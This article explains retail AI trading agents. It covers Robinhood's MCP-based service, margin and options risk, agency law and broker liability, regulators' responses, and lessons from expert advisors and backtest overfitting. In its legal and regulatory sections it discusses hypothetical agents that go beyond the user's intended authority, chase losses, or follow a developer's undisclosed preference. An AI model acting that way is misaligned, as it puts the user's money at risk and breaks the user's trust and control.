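# How a language-model agent should act when a retail user gives it trading authority

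## Language-model agents in retail brokerage accounts

A trading agent is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that can read a brokerage account and place orders in it through software tools. Professional firms have traded by computer for decades, but in 2026 retail investors, ordinary people trading their own money, became able to hand the job to a general-purpose model by writing to it in plain English. Once the user gives the agent trading authority, meaning permission to place orders in the account, it can buy and sell without the user approving each trade.

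Suppose a user deposits $10,000 and tells the agent to grow it without losing too much. The agent's mandate is that instruction plus anything else the user has told it about what to trade, for what purpose and at what risk. Here the mandate leaves nearly everything open: which assets to buy, how much of each, and how long to hold them. This freedom is the agent's discretion, and it varies a great deal with the instruction. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives an example from a demonstration of one such service, "Buy $200 of Ford stock", which leaves the agent almost no discretion.

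### One trade, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a connection to the broker to trade. The usual connection is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* defines as an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps and services. The broker runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The user's AI application shows this list to the model. When the model writes a request for one of the tools, the application passes the request to the broker's server. The server carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model reads before continuing.

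*Trading with your agent*, published by the US broker Robinhood, gives an early list of ten tools that an agent can call. In an example purchase, the agent first calls `get_portfolio` and finds $10,000 in cash and no shares. It searches the web for market news, reasons in text about what the user wants, and decides to put $3,000 into a fund that tracks the US stock market. It calls `get_equity_quotes` to get the fund's price, say $250 a share. It then calls `review_equity_order` to simulate an order for 12 shares and check for warnings, and places the real order with `place_equity_order`. Robinhood passes the order to a trading firm or an exchange, which executes it, and the user gets a notification on their phone. The account now holds 12 shares and about $7,000 in cash. The next time the agent runs, it reads this new state and repeats the process.

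*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the same cycle in more general terms: the agent perceives the market, draws on memory, reasons, executes, and takes the outcome into account the next time. The survey contrasts this with older quantitative models, which typically forecast a price or a return and leave the other steps to somebody else.

The user's mandate affects this cycle only at the reasoning step. An order consists of a symbol, a direction, a quantity and perhaps a price, and nothing in it records that the user wanted to avoid losing too much. The broker can reject an order that the account cannot pay for, but the model must determine whether 12 shares or 40 would suit the user. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but only after the trade executes.

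### Orders, borrowed money and options

The 12 shares are a position, a holding in one asset. The agent can open a position with a market order, which buys immediately at the best available price, or with a limit order, which buys only at a stated price or better. A market order is nearly certain to execute, but in a thinly traded stock the price may be much worse than the last quote. A limit order prevents this, but it may never execute.

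So far the user can lose no more than the shares cost, but leverage changes this. If the agent adds $10,000 borrowed from the broker to the user's $10,000 and buys $20,000 of stock, the leverage is two to one, and the user loses 20% of their own money if the stock falls 10%. Traders call this buying on margin. The account serves as security for the loan, and the broker requires the user's own stake to stay above a minimum percentage of the holdings' value. With a minimum of 25%, the stock's value can fall to about $13,300 before the broker demands more cash. By then the user has lost two thirds of the deposit, and if the cash does not arrive, the broker may sell the shares, possibly at the worst moment.

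A short sale is a bet on a falling price. The trader borrows shares, sells them, and has to buy them back later to return them. Someone who sells 100 borrowed shares at $50 receives $5,000. If the price climbs to $80, buying them back costs $8,000 and the loss is $3,000. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high the price can rise.

Options need a little more care because buying one and selling one carry very different risks. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price up to a set date, and a put option is the right to sell it. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and a call with a fixed price of $50 costs $2 a share. One contract normally covers 100 shares, so the buyer pays $200. If the stock is at $50 or lower when the contract expires, the buyer loses only the $200. If it is at $60, the contract is worth $1,000 and the buyer has made $800. The seller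 keeps the $200 in the first case and loses $800 in the second, and a call seller who does not own the shares has no limit on losses. Selling options therefore tends to bring frequent small gains and an occasional very large loss, so an account run this way can look safe for months.

### What the brokers offer

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, at first for stocks only (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money the customer moves into it. The app shows each trade as it happens, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. A customer could lose everything, according to both Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* and Robinhood's own risk warning. Robinhood holds the customer responsible for every trade the agent places.

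A connected agent can trade only in its designated account, but it can see the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts at Robinhood. This access reduces the customer's privacy, but it may also let the agent tell whether the $10,000 is most of what the user owns or a small part of it, and a sensible reading of "too much" in the mandate would surely depend on that.

The service grew quickly, though it started with no customers. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July. In its results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) counted nearly 100,000 customers with over $100 million in these accounts, or roughly $1,000 each. Robinhood (2026) had more than 150,000 customers by 29 September, when it announced the next version of the service. The comparison site Finder cites a company figure of about 200,000 customers and more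 than $1.6 billion in trades. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on 27 October that the accounts held over $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

That is still fewer than one in a hundred of Robinhood's customers. But agents seem to trade the money often. Within about half a year of launch, they had made $1.6 billion in trades, more than six times the $250 million in the accounts, although a few very busy accounts could explain much of this. Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of the tools on the early list only look something up, so the number of actual trades must be far smaller, although Roberts describes these uses as transactions.

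Many early users were experimenting. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers used the accounts mainly for research, while others competed against an agent or set several agents against each other. Someone running such a contest with $1,000 probably wants riskier trades than someone investing savings, yet both might give their agents much the same instruction.

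Robinhood has also expanded what agents can trade, adding options soon after launch and crypto by the end of July. According to Finder, agents can now buy stocks and place orders in options and crypto, but they cannot sell stocks short or combine several options in one order, and futures and event contracts (bets on a stated outcome) are not yet available.

Until September, a customer had to bring an outside agent and connect it through MCP. Robinhood Agents, announced on 29 September, runs inside the app, so the customer needs no other AI service. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the user could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and could cap how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood Agents asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists a feature called Loops as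 coming soon. Loops will let an agent research and trade on a schedule or around the clock.

Costs are easy to overlook in small accounts. Robinhood sells agents access to extra data, and the most expensive subscription, for finding options trades, costs $30 a month. Over a year, that is 3.6% of a $10,000 account and 36% of a $1,000 account. Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades, but it earns money from the firms it sends customers' orders to, so it has a reason to welcome agents that trade often.

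Other brokers have similar services. According to Roberts, users of eToro, Public and Coinbase can connect their own agents through MCP, and Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* adds Webull. Finder notes that Webull's agents can also trade futures and event contracts. It disagrees with Roberts about Public, reporting that Public keeps the AI inside its own app, as the broker SoFi does.

It is hard to tell whether any of this makes money for users. The Information wrote in July that it was too early for even the firms involved to judge. Academic tests are little help either. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that evaluated an agent's trades against a real or simulated market, but only 47 of them reported explicit transaction costs, which matter a great deal to anyone who trades often.

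### Robo-advisers, fixed rules and chatbots

Automated investing for ordinary people is older than language models, and the agent in the $10,000 account resembles several earlier services but differs from each.

A robo-adviser is a service in which a firm uses software to manage a customer's portfolio, usually by dividing the money among funds based on the customer's answers about goals and risk. Robinhood's version, Robinhood Strategies, is run by a registered investment adviser and charges a small percentage fee. At the end of July it had over 300,000 customers and nearly $2 billion, or around $6,500 per customer. With a robo-adviser, the firm chooses the method and takes on managing the money, whereas a customer who uses an agent picks the model and writes the instructions. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit what the agent does.

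A fixed-rule program trades whenever certain conditions hold. The best-known retail examples are the expert advisors of the MetaTrader platform. The rule can be very bad, but the program's owner can read it, test it on past prices, and expect the same order from the same data every time. A language model has no single rule to inspect, and it may respond differently to the same account when the news or the wording of the request changes. In practice, the two kinds of program can do some of the same work. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops by 2% or more in a day, which a fixed-rule program could also do. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which no simple rule could do.

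A trading agent can use the same model as a chatbot that only gives advice, but it has tools for placing orders. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* pointed out that when Robinhood launched its service in May, ChatGPT could analyse a user's finances but could not trade. However, customers can also connect ChatGPT to Robinhood through MCP, which lets it place orders. Bad advice leads to a trade only if the user acts on it, whereas an agent may already have made a mistaken trade by the time the user hears of it.

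### What the $10,000 instruction leaves open

The agent has to decide what the user's words mean. "Too much" might be $500 to one person and $4,000 to another, and "grow" could mean doing better than a savings account or doubling the money within a year. Most of Robinhood's sample prompts are more specific, and The Decoder noted that "Just make money" was not yet among them.

The agent has to decide when to stop. A user can set a loss limit, a stated loss at which the agent must stop or change what it does, but this user has not set one. A cap on the size of each trade does not replace a loss limit, because an agent can still lose $3,000 through many small trades. A loss limit also needs a starting point from which to measure the loss. If the account rises from a $10,000 deposit to $12,000 and then falls to $10,200, the user is still $200 ahead of the deposit, but the drawdown, the fall from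 the account's highest point so far, is 15%.

The agent has to decide when to ask for confirmation, meaning the user's approval of a specific order or plan. Confirmation would resolve much of the doubt before, say, the first purchase of an option. But a user who has to approve everything gains little from having an agent, and the user may be asleep when an agent that trades overnight needs an answer.

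The agent also has to decide what to do after a loss. If the account has fallen from $10,000 to $8,000, it needs a 25% gain to recover, and the fastest ways to get there are the riskiest. The tool that returns the agent's positions also returns what each one cost, so the agent sees the loss before it picks the next order. Taking more risk to win back an earlier loss is called loss chasing. An agent could find a reason to do this in the instruction to grow the money, and a reason not to in the rest of the same sentence.

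## What authority the user gives and who answers for it

An agent with $10,000 and an open instruction is much like a person hired to look after someone else's money, and the law has long had rules for such people. Some of these rules determine whether a trade belongs to the user, who must then pay for it, and others determine whether anyone has to compensate the user for a bad trade. Much of the dispute over trading agents comes from treating these as the same question, when a user may have to pay for a trade that was someone else's fault.

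In this law, authority is the power to act for another person in a way that binds them. Mere execution means using that power to carry out an order whose terms the user has fixed. If the user leaves a term open, the agent has discretion over that term.

### From execution to discretion

A user who writes "buy 10 shares of X now" has fixed the security, the direction, the quantity and the time. The agent may still choose between a market order and a limit order, but the investment decision is the user's. "Buy X when it looks cheap" fixes only the security and the direction. The agent has to decide what counts as cheap, when the price has reached that level, and how much of the account to spend. "Invest this for me" fixes only the sum and leaves every other decision to the agent.

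The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms in the United States. Its rule *3260. Discretionary Accounts* allows a firm or its representative to use discretion in a customer's account only if the customer has first authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The rule exempts the choice of time and price when the customer has ordered "a definite amount of a specified security". This exemption ends with the business day unless the customer signs and dates a written instruction extending it.

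"Buy 10 shares of X now" falls within the exemption. "Buy X when it looks cheap" falls outside it because it gives no amount. "Buy 10 shares of X when it looks cheap" would qualify until the close of business that day, and an employee who wanted to wait longer for a better price would need the customer's signature. "Invest this for me" needs full written authority. The firm must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's resources and the character of the account.

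Rule 3260 binds brokerage firms and their staff, so it does not bind a customer's own ChatGPT. A New York Stock Exchange rule covers orders from someone other than the customer, and FINRA once proposed adding it to Rule 3260, according to a comment letter from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2015). Rule 3260 currently has no such clause, and it is unclear whether a language model would count as "someone" under one.

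In Spain, a service that trades without any action by the client before each order counts as portfolio management, the regulated business of running clients' investments at the manager's discretion, and a firm needs authorisation to offer it. A single setting can therefore change the legal character of the service. When a user tells an agent to "invest this for me", the agent only proposes trades if the user must approve each one, but the service becomes portfolio management if the user switches approval off.

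The Spanish test fits less well when the user leaves the agent nothing to decide, as with Robinhood's sample instruction to buy a stock after every 2% drop. Read literally, the test would count this as portfolio management because the user does nothing before each purchase. But European law defines portfolio management as discretionary, which suggests that such an instruction should not count.

### What the agent may take the user to want

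Rules like these cover when an agent needs permission to use discretion, but they give little guidance on how to use it. Agency law, the general law of acting for others, is a better source for that. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is its standard American summary. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A human agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it.

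Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law textbook, explains how an agent should read an unclear instruction. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. Authority also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the task, so a driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol. But in another example, a man hires an agent to buy first-edition books, and the seller slips in a clause requiring arbitration of the man's old claims about school bullying. The agent's authority to buy the books does not extend to accepting that clause.

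The test settles only some trades under the instruction "grow it without losing too much". If the user once mentioned that losing $500 would mean missing the rent, then a $500 loss is too much, even if other investors would mean something different by the phrase. If the user has said nothing like that, a broad stock fund is surely within the agent's authority. Selling call options on shares the account does not own is almost certainly outside it, even if the broker would accept the order, because the possible loss has no limit. A fund that holds only chipmakers falls somewhere between these cases, and the law sets no numerical limit that would decide it.

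Whether a trade was authorised depends on what the agent reasonably believed when it acted, not on whether the trade made money. Under the Restatement, authority also ends, even if no one withdraws it, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, if a user mentions in passing that they have lost their job, the agent's authority over the $10,000 may have changed.

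A trade outside the agent's authority may still bind the user under the doctrine of apparent authority. The doctrine applies when a third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorized to act because of something the principal said or did. Robinhood can see that the customer connected an agent and let it trade without approval, but it can't see the conversation about the rent, which took place in another company's app. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal rules for autonomous systems, notes that principals who want to escape an agent's acts typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. The argument about limits is weak against a broker that never saw them, but probably stronger against one that runs the agent itself and keeps a record of the user's instructions.

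All of this applies to a language model only by analogy, because only a person can be an agent in law. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On this view the user made the trade with a tool, much as if they had left a limit order with the broker overnight. The user pays for the shares whether the model is treated as an agent or a tool. But a tool cannot breach a duty, so a user who wants compensation has to seek it from a person or company behind the tool.

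### The broker's argument

Robinhood's answer is that the user should look in the mirror. When an agent places orders, Robinhood tells customers, "all investment decisions are yours". Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for the agent inside its own app, gives fuller reasons. The agreement covers employees who tested the product before release, so customers' terms may differ. Put as an argument, the broker's position runs roughly as follows:

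1. The user chose the agent and put money in its account.
2. The user instructed the agent, and could have insisted on approving every trade.
3. The agent only carries out what the user configured and authorised.
4. The broker neither recommends the trades nor controls the model.
5. Every investment decision is therefore the user's, and so is every loss.

Suppose the user has turned approval off and given the $10,000 instruction. The agent spends $3,000 on call options in a small drug company the user has never heard of, and the options expire worthless.

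Choosing the agent does little to show that the user is responsible for its trades, since people also choose their human managers, who still answer for what they buy. Users of Robinhood's in-app agent also have less choice, because Robinhood picks the models on offer and supplies the tools and ready-made skills. The employee test used one fixed model, run by Anthropic.

The user gave an instruction, but it didn't name a company, an option or an amount. The approval setting shows that the user could have made this decision, but not that they did. The agreement also warned employees that the setting might be missing or might not work during the test, but it still held them responsible for the trades.

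The argument fails at the third step. "Carrying out" is a fair description of buying 10 shares of X on request. But in the drug company case, the agent chose the company, the contract and the stake, and a government bond fund would have fitted the instruction at least as well. Robinhood's own disclosure describes the product as a way to "automate investment decisions", which is hard to reconcile with the customer making those decisions.

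The fourth step is much stronger, at least for an agent the customer brings from outside. A US broker's main duty to retail customers about what they buy comes from Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The rule applies when the broker makes a recommendation, and a broker that receives an order from a customer's ChatGPT has recommended nothing. The in-app agent is a harder case. The agreement states that the agent's output is not a recommendation and comes from another company's model, but a contract cannot settle what the law calls a recommendation. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, similarly argues that Robinhood's disclaimers in general allocate responsibility between Robinhood and its customer but leave open who is the adviser or the broker under federal law.

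So the conclusion is too strong. The premises support the view that the trade binds the user, and perhaps that the broker owes nothing for an outside agent's mistakes, but they do not show that the user decided to buy the options.

The broker's best reply is to drop that claim and argue that it still isn't responsible for the trades. When a customer gives a friend written permission to trade the account, the broker takes the friend's orders, and nobody supposes that this makes the broker the account's manager. The customer put in a limited sum, knew that the friend would choose the trades, and could end the arrangement at any time. Much the same is true of a customer who runs an expert advisor. If brokers had to answer for software they cannot inspect, many would simply block it, and customers who understand the risk would lose something they want.

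This reply seems right about the broker when the agent comes from outside. But a friend who trades for a customer owes the customer duties, and the customer can sue the friend. When a model takes the friend's place, nobody owes the customer those duties or can be sued for breaching them. With the in-app agent, the broker has also supplied the model that takes the friend's place.

The same gap appears in the rules against market manipulation. Under the employee agreement, the user takes full responsibility for manipulative order patterns that the agent generates, whether or not the user intended them. But the futures-market ban on spoofing covers only orders placed with the intent to cancel them. The Husch Blackwell lawyers conclude that it is unclear who, if anyone, has that intent when an autonomous agent places and withdraws the orders.

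### The duties of a human manager

A human in the agent's position would owe the user loyalty, obedience, care and candor, according to *AI agent agency*, a paper on how far the legal analogy goes. These duties are useful to a model because each describes conduct it can follow, whether or not a court could hold the model to it.

The duty of obedience carries over almost unchanged from human agents to language-model agents. A human agent must stay within the authority given and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. If the user has ruled out options contracts, the agent does not buy them, however good the opportunity looks.

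Care means the competence and diligence that people normally bring to the work. For a trading agent, this includes checking the account before placing an order, confirming that a news item is real, counting costs, and matching the risk to the user's circumstances. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, says that a firm giving advice would probably fail the last of these if it used a single prompt for all customers. A model's competence has to be tested, because an instruction to be careful does not make it competent.

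Candor, or disclosure, requires the agent to tell the user what they would want to know. For example, the agent should report that it took "too much" to mean $1,000, so the user can correct it if it misread them, and that the drug company options are now worthless.

The duty of loyalty is awkward to apply to a model. The Restatement forbids a human agent to take benefits from third parties in the principal's transactions, or to use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A model earns no money itself, so the conflicts come from the companies around it, such as a broker that earns money from the firms it sends orders to. If a developer secretly instructed the model to favour a certain fund, the model could not both obey the developer and be loyal to the user. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has dealt with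 incomplete instructions at length but has neglected loyalty.

Under agency law, a principal can consent to a human agent's conflict of interest, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a specific act or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A user who clicks to accept "all risk" has not given such consent. A model could follow the same rule by refusing to act on a preference that has not been disclosed to the user.

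A model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, and a court order against it would achieve nothing. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law to AI agents, argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties without being legal persons and would refuse illegal orders even from their users. This might improve how agents behave, but a user who lost $3,000 would still need a person or company to recover the money from.

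The model's developer, the broker, and any firm that packages the two into a product could each be held responsible for the agent's trades. US law defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others, and an investment adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A registered adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty. Debevoise concludes that the developer or operator of an agent that places trades could count as a broker, depending on what the tool does, and that an agent that gives investment advice could trigger registration as an adviser. The developer of a general-purpose model would presumably reply that it sells the same model to everyone and that nobody pays it for investment advice, but a company that markets an agent for trading would have a harder time making that argument.

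In April 2026, the SEC's staff issued a statement on software for trading crypto assets that are securities, which hints at where the line might fall. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), providers can avoid registering as brokers if they meet 12 conditions, including having no discretionary functions. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) stresses whether the user controls the terms of the transaction. By that measure, software that buys 10 shares of X on request looks like an interface, but software that acts on "invest this for me" seems to go beyond one. The statement covers only one kind of crypto software and gives only the staff's view.

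Perhaps the most workable arrangement is for each party to answer for what it controls. If the user capped orders at $500 and the broker's system let a $3,000 order through, the broker should bear the loss. If the user's instruction was to trade "without losing too much" and the model bought options in one drug company, the developer or the firm that configured the agent is the better candidate to bear it. A user who wrote "take any risk you like" has little basis for complaint. No regulator has adopted this arrangement for retail trading agents, and the parties would need good records of the instructions to apply it.

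### What regulators have done

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January 2026 one of its executives, Greg Ruppert, set out the list again. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, names seven risks:

- agents act without human approval;
- they go beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority";
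- their reasoning is hard to trace;
- they mishandle sensitive data;
- they lack knowledge of the field;
- badly designed rewards lead them to decisions that harm investors;
- they share the general faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts.

The words "actual or intended" matter for vague mandates because an agent can follow an instruction literally and still do something the user didn't intend. However, Ruppert was writing about brokerage firms' own use of agents, and the post creates no new requirements.

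On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats (2026) led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agents in retail accounts. The published letter has seven names on it, though the law firm Orrick (2026) counts eight. Four of the questions concern who answers for the agent. The members ask what obligations and liability AI developers have, and whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces the broker's own duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also ask when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents or the people who control them must act in the user's best interest.

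The other nine questions are about oversight and market risk. They cover whether the SEC consulted the brokers and AI firms or formally approved the launch, what safeguards it requires, and whether it has recommended particular ones such as funding limits, order-size limits and transaction logs. They also cover whether the models can comply with securities law, who may use customers' data, whether similar agents might all trade the same way at once, what happens when an agent acts on false information, and whether Congress needs to legislate.

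The members asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that none had appeared in public by 13 August, and no later reply has come to light. The SEC may have answered privately, and it is not obliged to answer a letter from the minority party. The post also reports that Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This seems to cover an agent that a broker builds into its own app, but leaves unclear who has deployed an agent when the customer connects one company's model to another company's account.

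The SEC's examination priorities for the year from October 2026 do not appear to fill the gap. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will look at advisers' conflicts of interest, brokers' recommendations and defences against AI-powered cyberattacks. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) highlights six priorities, which include deepfakes but not customers' trading agents.

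FINRA addressed agents again, more specifically, in its oversight report of 7 December 2026. As Almazora (2026) describes it in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, the report suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs, and make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests that agents have no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. These suggestions are about the firms' own AI. A broker that applied the suggestion about trading systems to its customers' agents would have to close the service that lets them trade. It is less clear whether the suggestions cover Robinhood's in-app agent, because the firm provides it but the customer gives it orders.

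## What went wrong with expert advisors and copy trading

Retail investors handed over trading decisions long before language models could place orders. Some ran fixed-rule programs such as MetaTrader's expert advisors, and others used copy trading, in which a service automatically repeats another trader's orders in the customer's account. Both attracted a good deal of fraud, but the failures that didn't involve fraud are more instructive for trading agents because they can happen again even if everyone involved is honest.

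### How an expert advisor trades

MetaTrader is software that a user connects to a broker, mainly to trade currencies and other leveraged products. The user attaches a program called an expert advisor to a price chart. MQL5's *Expert Advisors main event* explains that MetaTrader runs a part of the program called `OnTick` each time a new price arrives for the asset on that chart. The program looks up the price, checks whether its conditions are met, and if so sends an order to the broker's server.

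A common rule compares two moving averages. The program might hold the asset while the average of the last 10 daily prices is above the average of the last 50, and sell otherwise. The numbers 10 and 50 are parameters, which the user can change without rewriting the program.

MQL5's *Creating Expert Advisors*, a chapter of a guide for MetaTrader programmers, lists orders waiting in the market and the account's trading history as possible inputs alongside prices. An expert advisor can therefore react to its own losses if somebody wrote a rule for it. But it cannot take a sentence such as "grow it without losing too much" as input. The user has to turn "too much" into a number before the program starts, or accept the number the seller chose.

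Many users buy an expert advisor instead of writing one. MetaTrader has its own shop for them, and every product there comes with a free demo. The buyer can backtest the demo in the Strategy Tester, which simulates the program's trades on past prices. This will expose a program that doesn't work at all, but the seller had the same past prices available when choosing the parameters. The buyer should therefore expect a good backtest whether or not the trading rule has any merit.

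### Good backtests from worthless rules

MetaTrader 5's *Strategy Optimization* describes how to search for a trading program's parameters. The user sets a range and a step for each parameter, and the tester runs the program on the same past prices with every combination. If the short moving average has 10 possible lengths and the long one has 15, the tester makes 150 runs, and the user picks the best. A faster option, a genetic algorithm, tries only some of the combinations.

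The best of 150 results is partly due to luck. Overfitting means choosing parameters that suit chance patterns in the prices from one period. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* how much it can exaggerate a strategy's performance. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and expressed per year. A higher ratio means more return for the same variability.

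Suppose someone tries N independent strategies, none of which has any skill, on y years of prices. The true Sharpe ratio of each is zero. The best one in the backtest will nevertheless have an expected Sharpe ratio of about

[(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))] / √y

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. With ten strategies and one year of prices, the two terms come to 0.54 and 1.03, so the expected best is 1.57. More data helps only slowly, since even with five years of prices, 45 tries are enough to produce an expected best of 1. The 150 runs in the moving-average search count as fewer than 150 tries because they are not independent. A 50-day and a 60-day average, for example, give much the same trades. Anyone who doesn't know how many tries the seller made cannot tell how much of the result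 is luck.

Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of daily prices at random and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard statistical test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, even though the random prices contained no pattern to find.

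If later prices are just as random, such a rule should earn nothing before costs and lose money after them. It can do worse when returns tend to reverse, because the combination that did best in the past is then likely to do worst afterwards. Bailey and colleagues suggest this as one reason why so many quantitative funds appear to fail.

MetaTrader partly addresses this by letting the user hold back the last part of the price history, say a quarter, and then testing the most successful combinations on it. This is worth doing, but the held-back prices are a fair test only the first time they are used. If the user tests 100 combinations on a year of held-back prices and picks the best one, it could have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 by luck, if the 100 were independent. Some of the tester's settings also inflate results. One quick mode ignores commissions and never checks whether the account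 has enough money to keep its positions open. MetaTrader 5 recommends that mode only for rough estimates, but a buyer looking at a screenshot may not know which mode the seller used.

Studies of real strategies find much the same problem. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional programmers. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and the gap between backtest and later results was larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more often. Professionals seem to have the same problem. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment research firm, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted, in which performance fell by a median of 73% once they went live.

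Automated rules can work. Guecioueur (2023) studied investors who built machine-learning strategies on a trading platform and found that some benefited substantially. But results on new data varied widely, even among strategies that used the same information. An investor would have needed a way to pick the good strategies in advance, and the Quantopian results suggest that a backtest's Sharpe ratio is a poor guide.

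The National Futures Association, the US futures industry's self-regulatory body, requires member firms that advertise a trading system's hypothetical results to include a prescribed disclaimer. It must warn customers that actual results often differ sharply from hypothetical ones (NFA, 2019).

A live record is better evidence than a backtest, but a short one can mislead in the same way. Bailey and colleagues describe a manager who emails many people a market forecast, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager repeats this with only those who got the correct forecast. If the manager starts with 1,280 people, ten will have received seven correct forecasts in a row after seven months. A seller who starts many trading accounts and advertises only the survivors gets the same effect, and may not realise it.

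### Doubling after a loss

Some rules produce a good record without any search. A martingale doubles the stake after each loss so that one win recovers everything lost. MQL5's guide lists martingale and grid strategies among the cases where the program must calculate order sizes as it runs.

Suppose each trade is a fair bet that wins or loses the amount staked, with equal chances. The program starts each round with a $10 stake and doubles the stake after each loss. The first win ends the round with a $10 profit. For example, a win on the fourth bet brings in $80 after losses of $70. After seven losses in a row, the program ends the round at a loss and starts a new one.

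| Bet | Stake | Total loss if this bet also loses | Chance of losing this many in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | $20 | $30 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | $40 | $70 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | $80 | $150 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | $160 | $310 | 1 in 32 |
| 6 | $320 | $630 | 1 in 64 |
| 7 | $640 | $1,270 | 1 in 128 |

On average, 128 rounds produce 127 wins of $10, totaling $1,270, and one loss of $1,270, so the program's expected profit is zero.

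Trading costs make the program's expected return negative. Each bet in a round is twice as large as the one before and half as likely to happen, so the program stakes an average of $10 on each of the seven bets, or $70 a round. If the broker charges 1% of each stake, the program loses an average of 70 cents a round, because its expected profit before costs is zero.

The chance of at least one failure within 100 rounds is 1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. At one round per trading day, the other 46% of users have almost five months of profits without a losing day, and a $10,000 account grows by 10%. Their Sharpe ratio is undefined because the standard deviation of their daily returns is zero. A user with exactly one failure in the 100 rounds ends up $280 down.

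A buyer who sees only the daily results cannot tell this program from one with real skill, but the difference is visible in the individual orders. Even in a run of 100 successful rounds, the program would typically have staked $320 or more two or three times, to earn $10 each time.

A larger account would only delay failure. With the whole $10,000, the program could afford nine bets in a row and would fail in one round out of 512 on average. The chance of failure within 100 rounds would drop to 18%, but a failure would cost $5,110, and the expected profit would still be zero. Real markets can also be riskier than coin flips. Prices sometimes move in one direction for weeks, which makes long losing runs more common, and they can jump past the price at which a program was set to sell, as the Swiss franc did in January 2015.

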